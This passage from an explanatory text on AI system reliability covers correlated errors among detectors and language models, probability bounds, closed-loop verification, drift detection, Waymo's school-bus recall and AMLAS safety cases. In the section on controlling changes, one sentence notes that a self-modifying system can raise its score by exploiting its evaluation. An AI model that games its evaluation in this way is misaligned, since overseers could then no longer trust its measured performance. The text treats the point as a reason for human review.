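Suppose two teams build separate detectors for the shuttle, and each detector has the miss rates measured earlier: 0.0002 by day, 0.002 on dry nights and 0.05 in night rain. Each misses 86 people in 100,000. If their misses were independent overall, both would miss the same person 0.7 times in 1,000,000 encounters. But both do worse in the same conditions, so even if their misses are independent within each condition, both miss the same person 25 times in 1,000,000, almost always in night rain. Stopping the shuttle in night rain cuts each detector's miss rate by a little more than half, but cuts their joint miss rate from 25 to 0.4 in 1,000,000.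 The real joint rates would be somewhat higher, because some people are harder to detect than others in every condition.

Different inputs may be hard for versions built by different methods. The table compares two possible ranging sensors. Both have an average failure rate of 0.001, so if failures were independent, the ranging channel and the detector would fail together 0.9 times in 1,000,000 with either sensor.

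| Ranging sensor | Failure rate by day | On dry nights | In night rain | Both channels fail, per 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak in rain | 0.0005 | 0.0005 | 0.0505 | 25 |
| Weak in sunlight | 0.0011 | 0.0001 | 0.0001 | 0.3 |

A camera and a sensor with the opposite weakness fail together less often than they would if their failures were independent. Designers choosing a second channel should therefore look at where it fails as well as how often.

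#### AI programmers

Ron, Baudry and Monperrus repeated the 1986 experiment with AI coding agents (*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, 2026). They obtained 48 acceptable programs in three programming languages from five agent systems. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of one million tests, compared with the 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many programs contained the same geometrical mistake. To check whether three points would fit inside a circle of a given size, they computed the circle that passes through all three, which is not always the smallest circle that contains them. Programs by different agents in different languages often failed on exactly the same tests.

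Majority voting still reduced failures, from an average of 387 for a single program to 131 over all possible groups of three. But one program accounted for 10,469 failures, while the other 47 averaged about 173, so most of the improvement came from outvoting that one program. Voting can also increase failures on the hardest inputs. If 60 percent of programs get an input wrong, the majority of three randomly chosen programs is wrong 65 percent of the time.

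### Correlated errors in language models

Two detectors trained on the same images may both miss people carrying ladders if those images include none. Language models have a similar problem because their developers train them on overlapping text with similar methods. Calling one model repeatedly, as in step-by-step voting, can remove its random errors but not its consistent ones, so developers often add a second model.

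*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to about 14,000 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with the 33 percent expected if they had chosen at random among the three wrong answers. In a second dataset, with 349 models and more options per question, the figures were 42 and 13 percent. More accurate models agreed on wrong answers more often, even after the researchers accounted for shared companies and architectures. Mistakes in the answer key may explain part of this, because two models that both give the right answer would then appear to make the same error.

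Agreement between models is therefore weaker evidence that an answer is correct than it seems. Suppose the maintenance assistant puts every question to two models and refers the question to a person if their answers differ. If both models are wrong on the same 50 of 1,000 questions and give the same wrong answer to 60 percent of those, 30 wrong answers reach technicians because the models agree on them. Kim and colleagues also found that a model used as a judge overrates less accurate models because it marks the errors it shares with them as correct.

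Forecasting provides similar evidence. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions, compared with typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. Averaging three forecasts with equally large errors reduces the variance of the error by only 15 percent if the correlation is 0.77, compared with 53 percent if it is 0.2. Newer models have replaced GPT-4o, but Kim and colleagues' results give no reason to expect the errors of better models to be less correlated.

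#### Two agents on the same task

In *Agent Behavioral Contracts II*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) measured how often the agents in a two-agent system failed together. The first agent always ran Mistral Small and passed its work to the second, which ran one of three models. Each pairing ran 6,000 retail and financial tasks, and conventional code scored the results.

| Second agent | Its failure rate | Both failed, as a share of tasks where either failed |
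|---|---|---|
| Same model | 37% | 90% |
| Different model, same vendor | 51% | 74% |
| Different model, different vendor | 37% | 79% |

The first agent failed on about 39 percent of tasks. If two instances of the same model had failed independently at that rate, both would have failed on only 24 percent of the tasks where either failed. Some of the observed 90 percent overlap may come from propagation, because a bad handoff makes the second agent's job harder. But in another arrangement, the failures of two instances that never saw each other's output still overlapped on 83 to 85 percent, so propagation cannot explain most of the overlap.

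Using a different model reduced the association to a limited extent in all three arrangements the researchers tried. In the main experiment, the model from another vendor still failed on 87 percent of the tasks that the first agent failed.

Changing the vendor as well as the model had no consistent further effect. The table shows more overlap with a different vendor, but overlap also depends on how often each agent fails. The second model from the same vendor was weaker and failed alone on 757 tasks, which lowered its overlap. The log odds ratio, a measure of association that allows for different failure rates, did not differ significantly between the two vendors' models in the main experiment. Bhardwaj and colleagues had predicted a reduction and report this as a null result.

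They tested only one substitute of each kind, so the result doesn't show that vendors never matter. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company agreed on wrong answers about 2 percentage points more often in the set of 71 models. An effect that small could easily go unnoticed in a comparison of two substitutes. The substitutes also differed in ability, which makes it harder to tell whether a model fails in different ways or just at a different rate.

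A second instance of the same model would be a poor checker for the maintenance assistant. A different model would probably be better, but some checks, such as checking a procedure's date, can be done by a conventional program, which is less likely than either model to share the assistant's errors.

### Bounds that assume nothing about dependence

Correlated failures make a chain, in which both steps must work, more reliable than it would be if failures were independent. They make a backup less reliable, because it fails when both components fail together. Bhardwaj and colleagues tested this with two instances of the same model. If the instances had failed independently, both would have succeeded on 38 percent of tasks and both would have failed on 15 percent. In the experiment, both succeeded on 60 percent and both failed on 36 percent.

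Engineers who know nothing about the dependence can still calculate a guaranteed minimum for a chain. The chain fails only if at least one component fails, and the probability of that is at most the sum of the components' failure probabilities:

```
P(all m components work) ≥ p₁ + p₂ + … + pₘ − (m − 1)
```

The bound is useful only for chains of very reliable components. If four components each work 99 percent of the time, all four work at once at least 96 percent of the time (3.96 − 3 = 0.96), close to the 96.1 percent that independence would give. If each works 75 percent of the time, the lower bound is zero (3 − 3), while independence would give 32 percent.

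Without information about dependence, the engineers can't give the shuttle's two channels any credit for redundancy. They can say only that both fail together at most once in 1,000 encounters, which is already the bound for one channel alone. To support a lower bound, they need to measure how often the channels fail together. If the site records 100,000 encounters in a year with no joint failures, the zero-failure bound gives a joint rate of at most 30 in 1,000,000. That is much lower than 1,000 in 1,000,000, but still 30 times the target.

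#### How joint measurements tighten the bound

Joint measurements can also help with chains, even if nobody has tested all the components together. Suppose three components each work on 60 percent of tasks. These rates alone don't guarantee that all three ever work on the same task. But suppose tests of each pair show that both components work on 46.5 percent of tasks. Then out of every 1,000 tasks, component 1 works on 600, and components 2 and 3 each work on 465 of those 600. These two groups of 465 must share at least 465 + 465 − 600 = 330 tasks, so all three components work on the same task at least 33 percent of the time.

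Bhardwaj and colleagues use linear programming to do this for larger groups. Four components, for example, have 16 possible patterns of success and failure. A solver finds the lowest probability that all four work under any assignment of probabilities to those patterns that fits the measurements. Because the measurements come from a limited sample, the method uses a confidence interval for each one instead of a single value.

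They applied it to four agents on 717 tasks. Using success rates for single agents and pairs, the method guaranteed with 95 percent confidence that all four would succeed at least 24.6 percent of the time. Adding the rates for groups of three raised this to 41.2 percent. All four actually succeeded on 53.3 percent of the tasks, and a confidence bound computed directly from that count would guarantee about 50 percent. A team that can run the whole system should therefore use the direct bound. The method is more useful when some groups of components have been tested together but the full set has not.

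Fitting a standard statistical model of dependence can give badly wrong results, even though it seems easier. Bhardwaj and colleagues simulated three components whose individual and pairwise success rates fitted such a model perfectly, but all three succeeded together less often than the model implied. The model's nominal 95 percent lower bound was valid in 36 percent of trials with 250 tasks and in 1 percent of trials with 2,000. More data made the bound worse because it narrowed the uncertainty around the wrong value. The linear program's bound held in every trial.

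### Component contracts

A component contract specifies what a component guarantees if its inputs meet certain assumptions. To combine two contracts, engineers check that the first component's guarantee implies the second component's assumption. For example, if the retrieval step guarantees that the procedure it returns is current according to the register, the drafting step can assume this about the procedure it receives.

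Bhardwaj and colleagues add further conditions for agents. An agent's output must have the type the next agent expects, and the first agent must not have permission to do anything the next agent's rules prohibit. If an agent recovers from an error, its output must still meet the next agent's assumptions. This last condition would be easy to overlook in the maintenance assistant, where the retrieval step might recover from an offline register by returning a saved copy of the procedure, which could be out of date.

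A contract can also look adequate but cover the wrong property. Suppose the shuttle's detector guarantees that it finds a person in at least 95 percent of images in good light, and the tracker relies on the detector never missing a person in five consecutive images. A detector that misses someone in five consecutive images out of 100 meets its contract but breaks the tracker's assumption. The detector's contract must also limit the number of consecutive misses.

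A guarantee for a learned component is usually only a probability that it meets its contract. If the retrieval and drafting steps each meet their contracts 99 percent of the time, and the handoff between them is sound 99.9 percent of the time, the chain works at least 97.9 percent of the time, whether or not the failures are independent. Multiplying the three figures gives nearly the same result but assumes independence.

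### Feedback loops

In a feedback loop, an error in a camera's estimate can steer a vehicle to a position where the camera works less well. Engineers therefore need to analyse the camera, the controller and the vehicle's movement together, which is called closed-loop verification.

#### An aircraft on a taxiway

Suppose a learned component estimates an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, like the one in Collins Aerospace's demonstration. In this simplified example, a controller steers once a second to remove half the estimated distance:

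```
new distance = distance − 0.5 × (distance + camera error) + disturbance
```

The analysis assumes that the camera error is never more than 1 metre and that wind and bumps never move the aircraft by more than 0.25 metres a second. If the aircraft starts within 1.5 metres of the line, its distance after one second is at most 0.75 + 0.5 + 0.25, or 1.5 metres. The same reasoning applies to every later second, so by induction the aircraft always stays within 1.5 metres. The proof requires the camera's contract to hold everywhere within 1.5 metres of the line. If engineers have tested the camera only within 1 metre, the aircraft can drift to places where they have not tested it.

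A single estimate that is wrong by 4 metres could put the aircraft 3 metres off the line. If each estimate has a 1 in 10,000 chance of breaking the contract, the chance of at least one breach during a ten-minute taxi with 600 estimates is up to 6 percent. Bringing that below 1 in 100,000 without assuming that breaches are independent would require a chance per estimate below about 1 in 60,000,000.

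Most breaches would not take the aircraft off the taxiway, so engineers can get a less pessimistic result by measuring how often the camera is wrong at each position and calculating how the aircraft moves between positions. Suppose the camera is wrong in 1 of 1,000 images near the line, and each such error moves the aircraft close to the edge. From there, a correct estimate brings the aircraft back and a wrong one takes it off the taxiway. The chance of leaving the taxiway in ten minutes is about 0.6 percent if the camera is wrong in 1 of 100 images near the edge, and about 6 percent if it is wrong in 1 of 10.

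The camera's average error rate hardly differs between the two cases, at 0.101 and 0.110 percent, because the aircraft is rarely near the edge. Images from ordinary taxiing would include few views from near the edge, so testers need to collect them deliberately. The calculation also assumes that the chance of an error depends only on the aircraft's position. A dirty lens could cause errors in many successive images and make the result far too optimistic.

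#### Perception error models

A perception error model replaces the sensor and the network with a statistical description of their errors. *Control Analysis and Design for Autonomous Vehicles Subject to Imperfect AI-Based Perception* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) models random noise in every measurement and missed detections that follow a Markov chain, in which the chance of a miss depends on whether the previous detection succeeded. A companion paper, *Approaches to Analysis and Design of AI-Based Autonomous Vehicles* (Yan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), adds a bias of limited size, such as the error from a camera that points slightly to one side.

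The researchers then work out whether the average squared error of the whole vehicle, such as its deviation from the right following distance, stays within a limit. For a single quantity measured at regular steps, their condition is that positive numbers P exist such that, for every mode i,

```
aᵢ² × (pᵢ₁P₁ + pᵢ₂P₂ + …) < Pᵢ
```

A mode is a state of the perception system, such as "detecting" or "missing". The vehicle's error grows or shrinks by a factor aᵢ in each step in mode i, and pᵢⱼ is the probability of going from mode i to mode j.

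A contract that limits only a detector's average miss rate can still allow the system's error to grow without bound, because the error also depends on how long the misses last. Suppose a car's error in following distance halves at each step when it detects the car in front and grows by 20 percent when it doesn't. If the detector misses the other car in half of all steps, independently each time, the average squared error stays bounded. If gaps in detection instead begin only once in 1,000 steps, but each continues to the next step with a probability of 0.7, the detector misses the car only about 0.3 percent of the time, yet the average squared error grows without bound. During a gap, the squared error grows by a factor of 1.44 per step while the chance that the gap lasts falls by a factor of 0.7, and 1.44 × 0.7 is slightly more than 1. Longer gaps therefore add more to the average than shorter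 ones, even though they are rarer.

Designers can also use the condition to choose a controller. They give the error model to a standard solver, which searches for settings that keep the error within the limit. Yan and colleagues apply the method to adaptive cruise control and car following, assuming that the vehicle's error follows linear equations and that the transition probabilities are known. Their controller can use different settings in each mode, so the system must be able to identify when the detector is missing something. Identifying a miss is realistic for a car the system was already tracking but not for a pedestrian it has never detected.

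A limit on the average squared error also does not guarantee safety. If the average is 1 square metre, the chance of an error of more than 5 metres at any given moment could still be as high as 4 percent.

*Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections* (Popov, Strigini and colleagues, 2025) estimates the probability of an accident instead. The simulated car moves between eight states, according to whether it is at an intersection, driving fast, and facing a hazard that requires braking. It may detect each hazard in time, detect it late, or overlook it until the hazard passes or an accident happens. The model can show which operating conditions and components contribute most to the risk. The rates of moving between states come from records of human driving, so the results may not fit an automated car that drives more cautiously and meets fewer hazards.

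### Can anyone check a camera's contract?

All these calculations depend on an assumption about the camera's errors that nobody can check for every real scene. The taxiway proof is valid if the camera is never wrong by more than 1 metre, but engineers cannot list every combination of light, rain, worn paint and parked vehicles the camera might meet, so even a perfectly verified controller would not give them a guarantee about the aircraft.

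One reply is to give up certainty and measure the errors statistically. Yan and colleagues point out that simulations cannot cover every driving scenario, and argue for analysing the errors mathematically. They write that their framework ensures the desired behaviour across all scenarios, but this holds only if the error model is right in all of them. If nobody recorded any errors in snow, the model contains none, and the calculation will not reveal the omission. A statistical contract therefore has the same limits as any other reliability claim based on testing.

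Engineers can also check the contract during operation, when they need to know only whether it holds for the current scene. The aircraft could compare the camera's estimate with its position from satellite navigation and stop if the two differ by more than the proof allows. Like any runtime monitor, this check must not fail in the same conditions as the component it monitors, and it must leave the aircraft enough time to stop. The proof would also have to account for the error in the satellite position.

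Site owners who control the surroundings can make the contract easier to meet. An airport could repaint the lines regularly, or bury a cable that a simple sensor can follow. This would not work on public roads, because nobody can put a marker on every pedestrian.

Closed-loop analysis is still useful when the camera's contract is uncertain, because it shows which errors matter. On the taxiway, testers can ignore errors of 20 centimetres and look for errors of more than a metre, especially near the edge. In the car-following example, they should measure how long detection gaps last before trying to reduce the average miss rate.

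## Keeping the evidence valid after release

Measurements of a detector's errors, including how long its detection gaps last, apply only to the version and conditions that engineers tested. After release, engineers have to notice when either changes and be able to tell whether the system's failure rate has changed too.

### What makes evidence expire

The inputs can drift, as when the site hires a night shift and the shuttle encounters more people in the dark. The right answer can also change while the inputs stay the same, which engineers call concept drift. Technicians may ask the maintenance assistant the same question about a pump every month, but the correct torque value changes when the manufacturer revises the procedure. Comparing new questions with old ones would not reveal this change.

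Developers cause other changes themselves when they retrain a model, reword a prompt or replace a tool. Before replacing a tool, they can test how fragile their system is by renaming the old tool's parameters or reordering the fields in its replies, as Rabanser and colleagues suggest.

A supplier may also update a language model without telling its customers. The maintenance assistant's developers could ask it the same 50 questions every night, all of which it normally answers correctly. If an update makes it fail on 4 percent of questions at random, the chance of at least one wrong answer on the first night is 87 percent. If it fails on only 1 question in 500, the chance is about 10 percent. Fixed questions are good at revealing broad changes but not narrow ones. Where the supplier allows it, developers should also specify an exact version of the model.

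Users also adapt to the assistant. Suppose it gives 20 wrong answers in 1,000, and technicians at first catch 16 of them by opening the source document. After a year of mostly good answers, they check less often and catch only 8. The number of wrong answers they apply to a machine rises from 4 to 12, although the model hasn't changed.

### Testing for drift

Engineers can compare two batches of data, such as last month's images and the images from the original test, or search old records for the moment when something changed. They can also use a sequential test to determine, after each new observation, whether to raise an alarm. Pan and colleagues point out that these methods serve different purposes, and that the choice should reflect the consequences of false alarms and late detection.

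A common sequential test is the cumulative sum, or CUSUM. Suppose the shuttle's detector loses a tracked person for at least two images in an average of 27 encounters a day, with a standard deviation of 5. The engineers want to know if the average rises to 32. They set the limit halfway between the two, at 29.5, and keep a running score S:

```
S = max(0, yesterday's S + today's count − 29.5)
```

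On ordinary days the count is usually below 29.5, so the score stays near zero. If the average rises, small excesses add up until the score passes a threshold. The table uses a standard approximation that treats the daily counts as independent and normally distributed.

| Alarm threshold | Average time between false alarms | Average delay if the count rises to 32 | Average delay if it rises to 29.5 |
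|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 4 months | 6 days | 17 days |
| 20 | 11 months | 8 days | 27 days |
| 25 | 2.5 years | 10 days | 38 days |

A simpler rule would raise an alarm whenever a single day's count exceeded 42, three standard deviations above the average. It would give a false alarm about every two years but would take an average of 44 days to detect a rise to 32.

The highest threshold looks like a good choice, since it takes only four days longer than the lowest to detect a large rise. But the real false-alarm rate would be higher than the one in the table, because wet weather can raise the count for several days in a row. The engineers could reduce this problem by comparing each day with earlier days of similar weather.

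The count also does not measure missed people directly. It excludes anyone the detector never reported, and it can rise harmlessly if a visiting school party produces many partly hidden pedestrians. An alarm is a reason to label a fresh sample of encounters and measure the miss rate again.

### Reporting failures and checking the correction

Reliability engineers use a loop called FRACAS (failure reporting, analysis and corrective action system). They report every failure, find and correct its cause, and test whether the failure rate fell. If repeated corrections lower the rate over time, they call the trend reliability growth.

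Each report needs the software version, the severity, the conditions and any human intervention. The loop also needs a record of exposure, which is how much the system was used, including when it didn't fail. The unit of exposure may be miles for a car, encounters for the shuttle, or task-hours or tool calls for an agent. Public collections of AI incidents usually lack this information, so Pan and colleagues would use them to classify causes but not to estimate rates.

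Suppose the shuttle's camera channel braked late 40 times in 100,000 encounters, and the team expected to prevent half of these cases by making the tracker keep tracks for longer. In the six months after the change, the channel braked late 10 times in 50,000 encounters. The count fell by 75 percent but the rate fell by 50 percent, because the second period had half as many encounters. If the change had made no difference, a result at least this favourable would occur about 3 percent of the time, so the change probably helped. After only one month, the team would have expected about three cases at the old rate and two at the new one, which is too small a difference to show whether the change had helped.

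Comparing results before and after a correction can mislead in other ways. Teams often act after an unusually bad month, and the next month would probably have been better anyway. Staff may also report more carefully once they know about a problem, which makes a successful correction look like a failure.

### Disengagements in California

Pan and colleagues apply this approach to driverless cars that four companies tested on public roads in California from December 2017 to November 2019. The companies had to report disengagements, which are occasions when a car leaves autonomous mode, and their monthly mileage. The model for each company is

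```
disengagements in month t ~ Poisson(miles in month t × exp(α + β × t))
```

Here α sets the initial rate per mile, and β is the monthly change in the logarithm of the rate. A negative β means the rate is falling.

| Company | Disengagements | Per 1,000 miles | β | Extra variance (φ) | Adjusted standard error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo | 224 | 0.083 | −0.021 | 2.03 | 0.016 |
| Cruise | 154 | 0.120 | −0.072 | 1.09 | 0.012 |
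| Pony AI | 43 | 0.225 | −0.146 | 2.99 | 0.042 |
| Zoox | 58 | 0.593 | +0.008 | 1.12 | 0.023 |

Waymo had the most disengagements but the fewest per mile, so the raw counts would give the wrong ranking.

Waymo's slope of −0.021 corresponds to a fall of about 2 percent a month. The basic Poisson model gives the slope a standard error of 0.011, which puts it 1.9 standard errors below zero, just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. A company could easily present this fall as progress.

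But a Poisson model assumes that the variance of each month's count equals its expected value, so with nine disengagements expected, the count should typically vary by about three either way. The squared deviations of Waymo's counts from the fitted trend were about twice as large as the model predicts (φ = 2.03). The standard error therefore has to be multiplied by the square root of 2.03, which raises it to 0.016 and leaves the slope only 1.3 standard errors below zero. The data are compatible with anything from a 47 percent fall to a 13 percent rise per year.

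Cruise's counts varied only slightly more than the model predicts, so adjusting for the extra variance makes little difference. Its slope is six standard errors below zero, which implies that its rate fell by roughly 44 to 68 percent a year. Pony AI's rate also clearly fell, even though its counts had more extra variance than Waymo's. Pan and colleagues conclude that Waymo should have kept monitoring instead of reporting progress. Waymo's result does not show that its cars failed to improve.

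The adjustment widens the uncertainty but does not identify its cause. Bad months may cluster, or a company may have changed its routes or mix of vehicles. The model also does not account for differences between individual cars.

Disengagements are also an imperfect measure of crash risk, because a test driver may take over when nothing would have happened, or fail to take over when the car does something dangerous. If Cruise's drivers had become less inclined to take over, its rate would have fallen without any improvement in the software. Because the data end in 2019, they are better evidence about the method than about today's driverless cars.

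### Waymo's school-bus recall

A recall by Waymo is an example of the same loop in a driverless fleet. The US road-safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published the company's account as *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025).

Waymo's cars have a feature that keeps them from blocking priority vehicles, including buses. In August 2025 Waymo released software with a new method for predicting what other road users intend to do. This method sometimes caused the software to classify a car that had stopped for a school bus as blocking the bus. The car then drove on while the bus still had its red lights flashing or its stop arm out. The feature that prevents blocking predated this release and had not caused this behaviour before.

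**Detection.** The first known case was on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 miles an hour for a school bus and then passed it. Waymo found this case through its own monitoring. The regulator, NHTSA, opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about an incident in Atlanta (NHTSA (2025), *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*). The fleet was driving about two million miles a week, so NHTSA thought similar incidents had probably occurred. By late November the school district in Austin, Texas, had documented 19 such incidents, according to an email from NHTSA's head of defect investigations (Topka (2025), in *School Bus Follow Up Austin*).

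In October Waymo's engineers investigated why such events had become more frequent and found the conflict between the two functions. On 30 October a company committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule. Waymo installed it on all 3,067 vehicles between 5 and 17 November, eight weeks after the first known case. The company reported 12 related citations and no collisions.

Austin's schools had asked Waymo to stop driving when children board and leave buses, and Topka asked in the email whether it had done so. No such restriction appears in the recall report. Waymo did restrict its operations while it developed fixes for two later problems. According to NHTSA, it tightened its weather limits after a fault that could take cars into flooded roads, and limited freeway driving after a fault involving closed construction zones.

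**Checking the fix.** NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of a failure in Austin on 12 January 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus and asked a remote human assistant whether the bus had active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. The failure was the same as before, but its immediate cause was the assistant's mistake.

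In November 2026 NHTSA opened a review of whether the fix was adequate, because most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix (Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026)). According to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026), the public filing withholds the total number of incidents, and Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

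The incident rate may have fallen even if most incidents came after the fix, because the fault was active for about nine weeks, while the period since the fix is much longer and the fleet has grown. If 60 percent of the incidents came after the fix, but the cars drove eight times as many miles in that period, the rate per mile would have fallen by about 80 percent. Miles are a poor measure of exposure, though, since school buses do not run in the holidays. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025) asks for a better measure, the number of times each car had encountered a stopped school bus. It also asks for the exact software version in every incident.

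With those figures, NHTSA could calculate the rate of the original fault, to judge the fix, and the rate of all illegal passes, to judge the cars. A large fall in the first rate would not be enough if cars still regularly drove past children.

### Controlling changes

Waymo's August release changed how the software predicted other road users, but the failure appeared in a feature nobody had changed. Change control is meant to catch such effects before release. Engineers record the exact configuration, work out what a change could affect, retest those parts, and keep the previous version ready to restore.

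If every update needed a regulator's approval, developers might leave known errors in place for months. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) therefore lets makers of medical devices with AI software ask for approval of certain updates in advance, as explained in its *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025). The plan describes the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and introducing them, and an assessment of their effects (Vecchione, *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*). Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can release the updates it covers without a new application. Other changes may still need one (Mondaq, *FDA issues guidance on AI for medical devices*).

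A similar plan for the shuttle might allow the team to retrain the detector on new images from the site while keeping the same camera and network design. The plan would fix the tests and pass marks in advance, so that nobody could relax them for a version that narrowly failed. Running in night rain would be outside the plan, because it would change the shuttle's intended use as well as its performance.

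How much retesting an update needs depends on what it can affect. Reasonable minimums for the two running examples might be:

| Change | Retest |
|---|---|
| The assistant's developers correct one document | Questions that retrieve the document |
| They reword the main prompt | All logged test questions, several times each |
| The supplier replaces the language model | The same, plus permissions, tool calls and refusals |
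| The shuttle's team retrains the detector | The regression suite, then 2,995 new encounters with the whole camera channel |
| The team fits a different lens | The same, plus detection distances and the limits of the operational design domain |

Rewording a prompt can affect any answer the assistant gives, even though it may look like a smaller change than retraining a detector. The regression suite comes first because it takes few resources to run and can reveal repairs that have made something else worse.

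The shuttle's team can collect the new encounters in shadow mode, in which the new version processes live images while the old one still controls the brakes. Collecting them takes about eleven days at the site's usual rate, so the team could release a new detector every month but not every day. Shadow mode is less informative for a new planner, because a planner's decisions change what happens next and the shuttle still follows the old planner's.

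The same rules apply to systems that modify themselves. Pan and colleagues would treat every change such a system keeps as a new version, test it independently, and compare failure rates before and after. They also want a person to confirm any change with serious consequences, because a higher score may mean only that the system has learned to exploit its evaluation.

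## Presenting and judging the case for a system

Before the shuttle can carry staff, someone outside the team has to judge its fault trees, test results, replay logs and change records. An assurance case uses this material as evidence in a structured argument that the system is acceptably safe for a stated use. Engineers usually call an assurance case about safety a safety case.

### Claim, argument and evidence

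In their templates for autonomous systems, Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021) at the British consultancy Adelard build cases from three elements. A claim is an assertion about a property of the system or part of it. Evidence is factual material, such as a test record. An argument explains why the evidence, or a set of smaller claims, justifies a larger claim. No test can directly support or refute "the shuttle is adequately safe", so people building a case divide such a claim into smaller ones until evidence can settle each of them. Any claim they leave unjustified is an assumption.

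Each step in the breakdown needs a side claim explaining why the step is valid. Suppose the team tests the detector on one shuttle and then claims the same miss rate for a second shuttle. The side claim is that the two shuttles are equivalent in every way that affects detection, including camera height. Authors often omit side claims from an outline to keep it short, but an assessor should ask for them, because weak reasoning in them is easy to overlook.

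Dong and colleagues argue that claims about learned components need to be probabilistic. No real detector finds every pedestrian, but a claim such as "the camera channel fails in at most 1 of 1,000 encounters" can be true and can be tested.

### One branch of the shuttle's case

Suppose the shuttle no longer runs in night rain, and the latest version of its camera channel has responded in time in all 2,995 test encounters. One branch of the case might look like this:

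```
CLAIM 1  Within its domain, the shuttle misses at most
         1 stop in 1,000,000 encounters.
└─ ARGUMENT  It misses a stop only if both channels fail.
   ASSUMPTION A  The channels fail independently.
   ├─ CLAIM 2  The ranging channel fails at most once in 1,000.
   │           (separate branch)
   └─ CLAIM 3  The camera channel fails at most once in 1,000.
      └─ ARGUMENT  A worse channel would probably have failed the test.
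         ASSUMPTION B  The test encounters represent actual use.
         ASSUMPTION C  The encounters are independent.
         ASSUMPTION D  The testers would have noticed a miss.
         ASSUMPTION E  The shuttle runs the version they tested.
         ASSUMPTION F  Nobody is trying to deceive the detector.
         └─ EVIDENCE  2,995 encounters, no misses (95% confidence)
```

The team can support assumption B with site logs and assumption D by mixing recordings of known misses into the test. Assumption A is the hardest to support. Until the team has better evidence for it, they should limit Claim 1 to at most 30 missed stops per 1,000,000 encounters, the rate that a year without a joint failure would support. The owners must then decide whether to accept up to three missed stops a year or keep an attendant on board.

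Even if A were true, Claim 1 would deserve less confidence than the test result. If the team holds Claims 2 and 3 with 95 percent confidence each, it can guarantee only 90 percent confidence that both are true. Reaching 95 percent for the pair would take about 3,700 encounters per channel instead of 2,995.

The branch also covers only the triggering of the brakes. Claim 1 could be true of a shuttle whose brakes don't work, so the full case needs another branch covering the brakes themselves.

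### The six stages of AMLAS

*Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)* (Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues, 2021) describes the University of York's method for building the part of a safety case that concerns a learned component. Each stage of the method ends with an argument based on a reusable pattern, and developers may have to return to an earlier stage if results are poor.

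| Stage | Main task | Products, besides the argument |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Scoping | Decide which of the system's safety requirements the component must meet | The requirements allocated to the component |
| 2. Requirements | Turn them into measurable requirements for the model | The model's requirements, and results of reviews or simulations that check them |
| 3. Data | Specify, collect and check the data | Justified data requirements, three separate datasets, a log of how the team made them, and validation results |
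| 4. Learning | Train and select a model | The model, a development log and internal test results |
| 5. Verification | Test the model on data kept out of development | Verification results and a log |
| 6. Deployment | Put the model into the system and test it there | Integration test results and a log of erroneous behaviour |

Stage 2 is easy to get wrong. In one of Hawkins and colleagues' examples, a car must identify pedestrians near a crossing from 50 metres away. This leads to a requirement that any box the detector draws around a pedestrian be at most 10 percent larger than the smallest box that would fit. A detector that never drew a box would meet this requirement, so the guidance adds others, such as identifying whether a person is present with an accuracy of at least 0.93. That number is only an illustration, and a team that copied it would still have to show how it relates to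 missed stops.

In stage 3, the data must be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. Hawkins and colleagues mention a model for detecting acute kidney failure that hospitals would use for both men and women, although 93.6 percent of its training data came from men. How labels are chosen also matters. In a study of retinal images, a model's errors fell by 30 percent when the researchers replaced labels chosen by a majority vote of three specialists with labels the same specialists had settled by adjudication.

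AMLAS covers only the component and assumes that engineers have already derived the right safety requirements for the system. They must state this assumption in the argument. The shuttle could therefore be unsafe even if the AMLAS case for its detector were faultless. The method also focuses on models trained on labelled examples before release. The maintenance assistant's developers, who buy their language model from a supplier, could not complete stage 3 because they cannot inspect its training data. They would have to rely more on tests of the whole assistant and on limits to what it may do.

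*Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies AMLAS to SMIRK, a pedestrian emergency-braking system. The full process produces 34 pieces of documentation, counting inputs and argument patterns. The paper is a useful model for the shuttle's team, but SMIRK runs in a simulator within a deliberately small operational design domain, so its results are weak evidence about real pedestrians.

### Arguing that performance survives a change in conditions

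*Arguing Reliability of Machine Learning-based Components* (2025), a paper from the University of Waterloo, objects that AMLAS does not adequately address changes in the operating environment, such as frost or dimmer light. The paper proposes an extension, AMLAS-r, in which developers argue before deployment that such changes will leave the component's performance "reasonably unaffected".

AMLAS already requires developers to set robustness requirements, including for lighting, so the disagreement is about how fully they must argue for robustness. A separate argument seems worthwhile, because a team can meet every robustness requirement it wrote and still have left out a condition such as frost.

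Reliability in this sense differs from a low probability of failure. A detector that misses 1 person in 20 in all weathers is steady but useless, while one whose miss rate rises in frost from 2 to 4 in 10,000 is less steady but still within the shuttle's allowed miss rate. The shuttle's case therefore needs a maximum miss rate for each expected change as well as a limit on how much performance may vary. If the team has not tested the detector in frost, the shuttle should not run in frost.

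### What standards and laws ask for

None of the main rules sets a permitted miss rate for a pedestrian detector, so developers have to derive one from the system's hazards.

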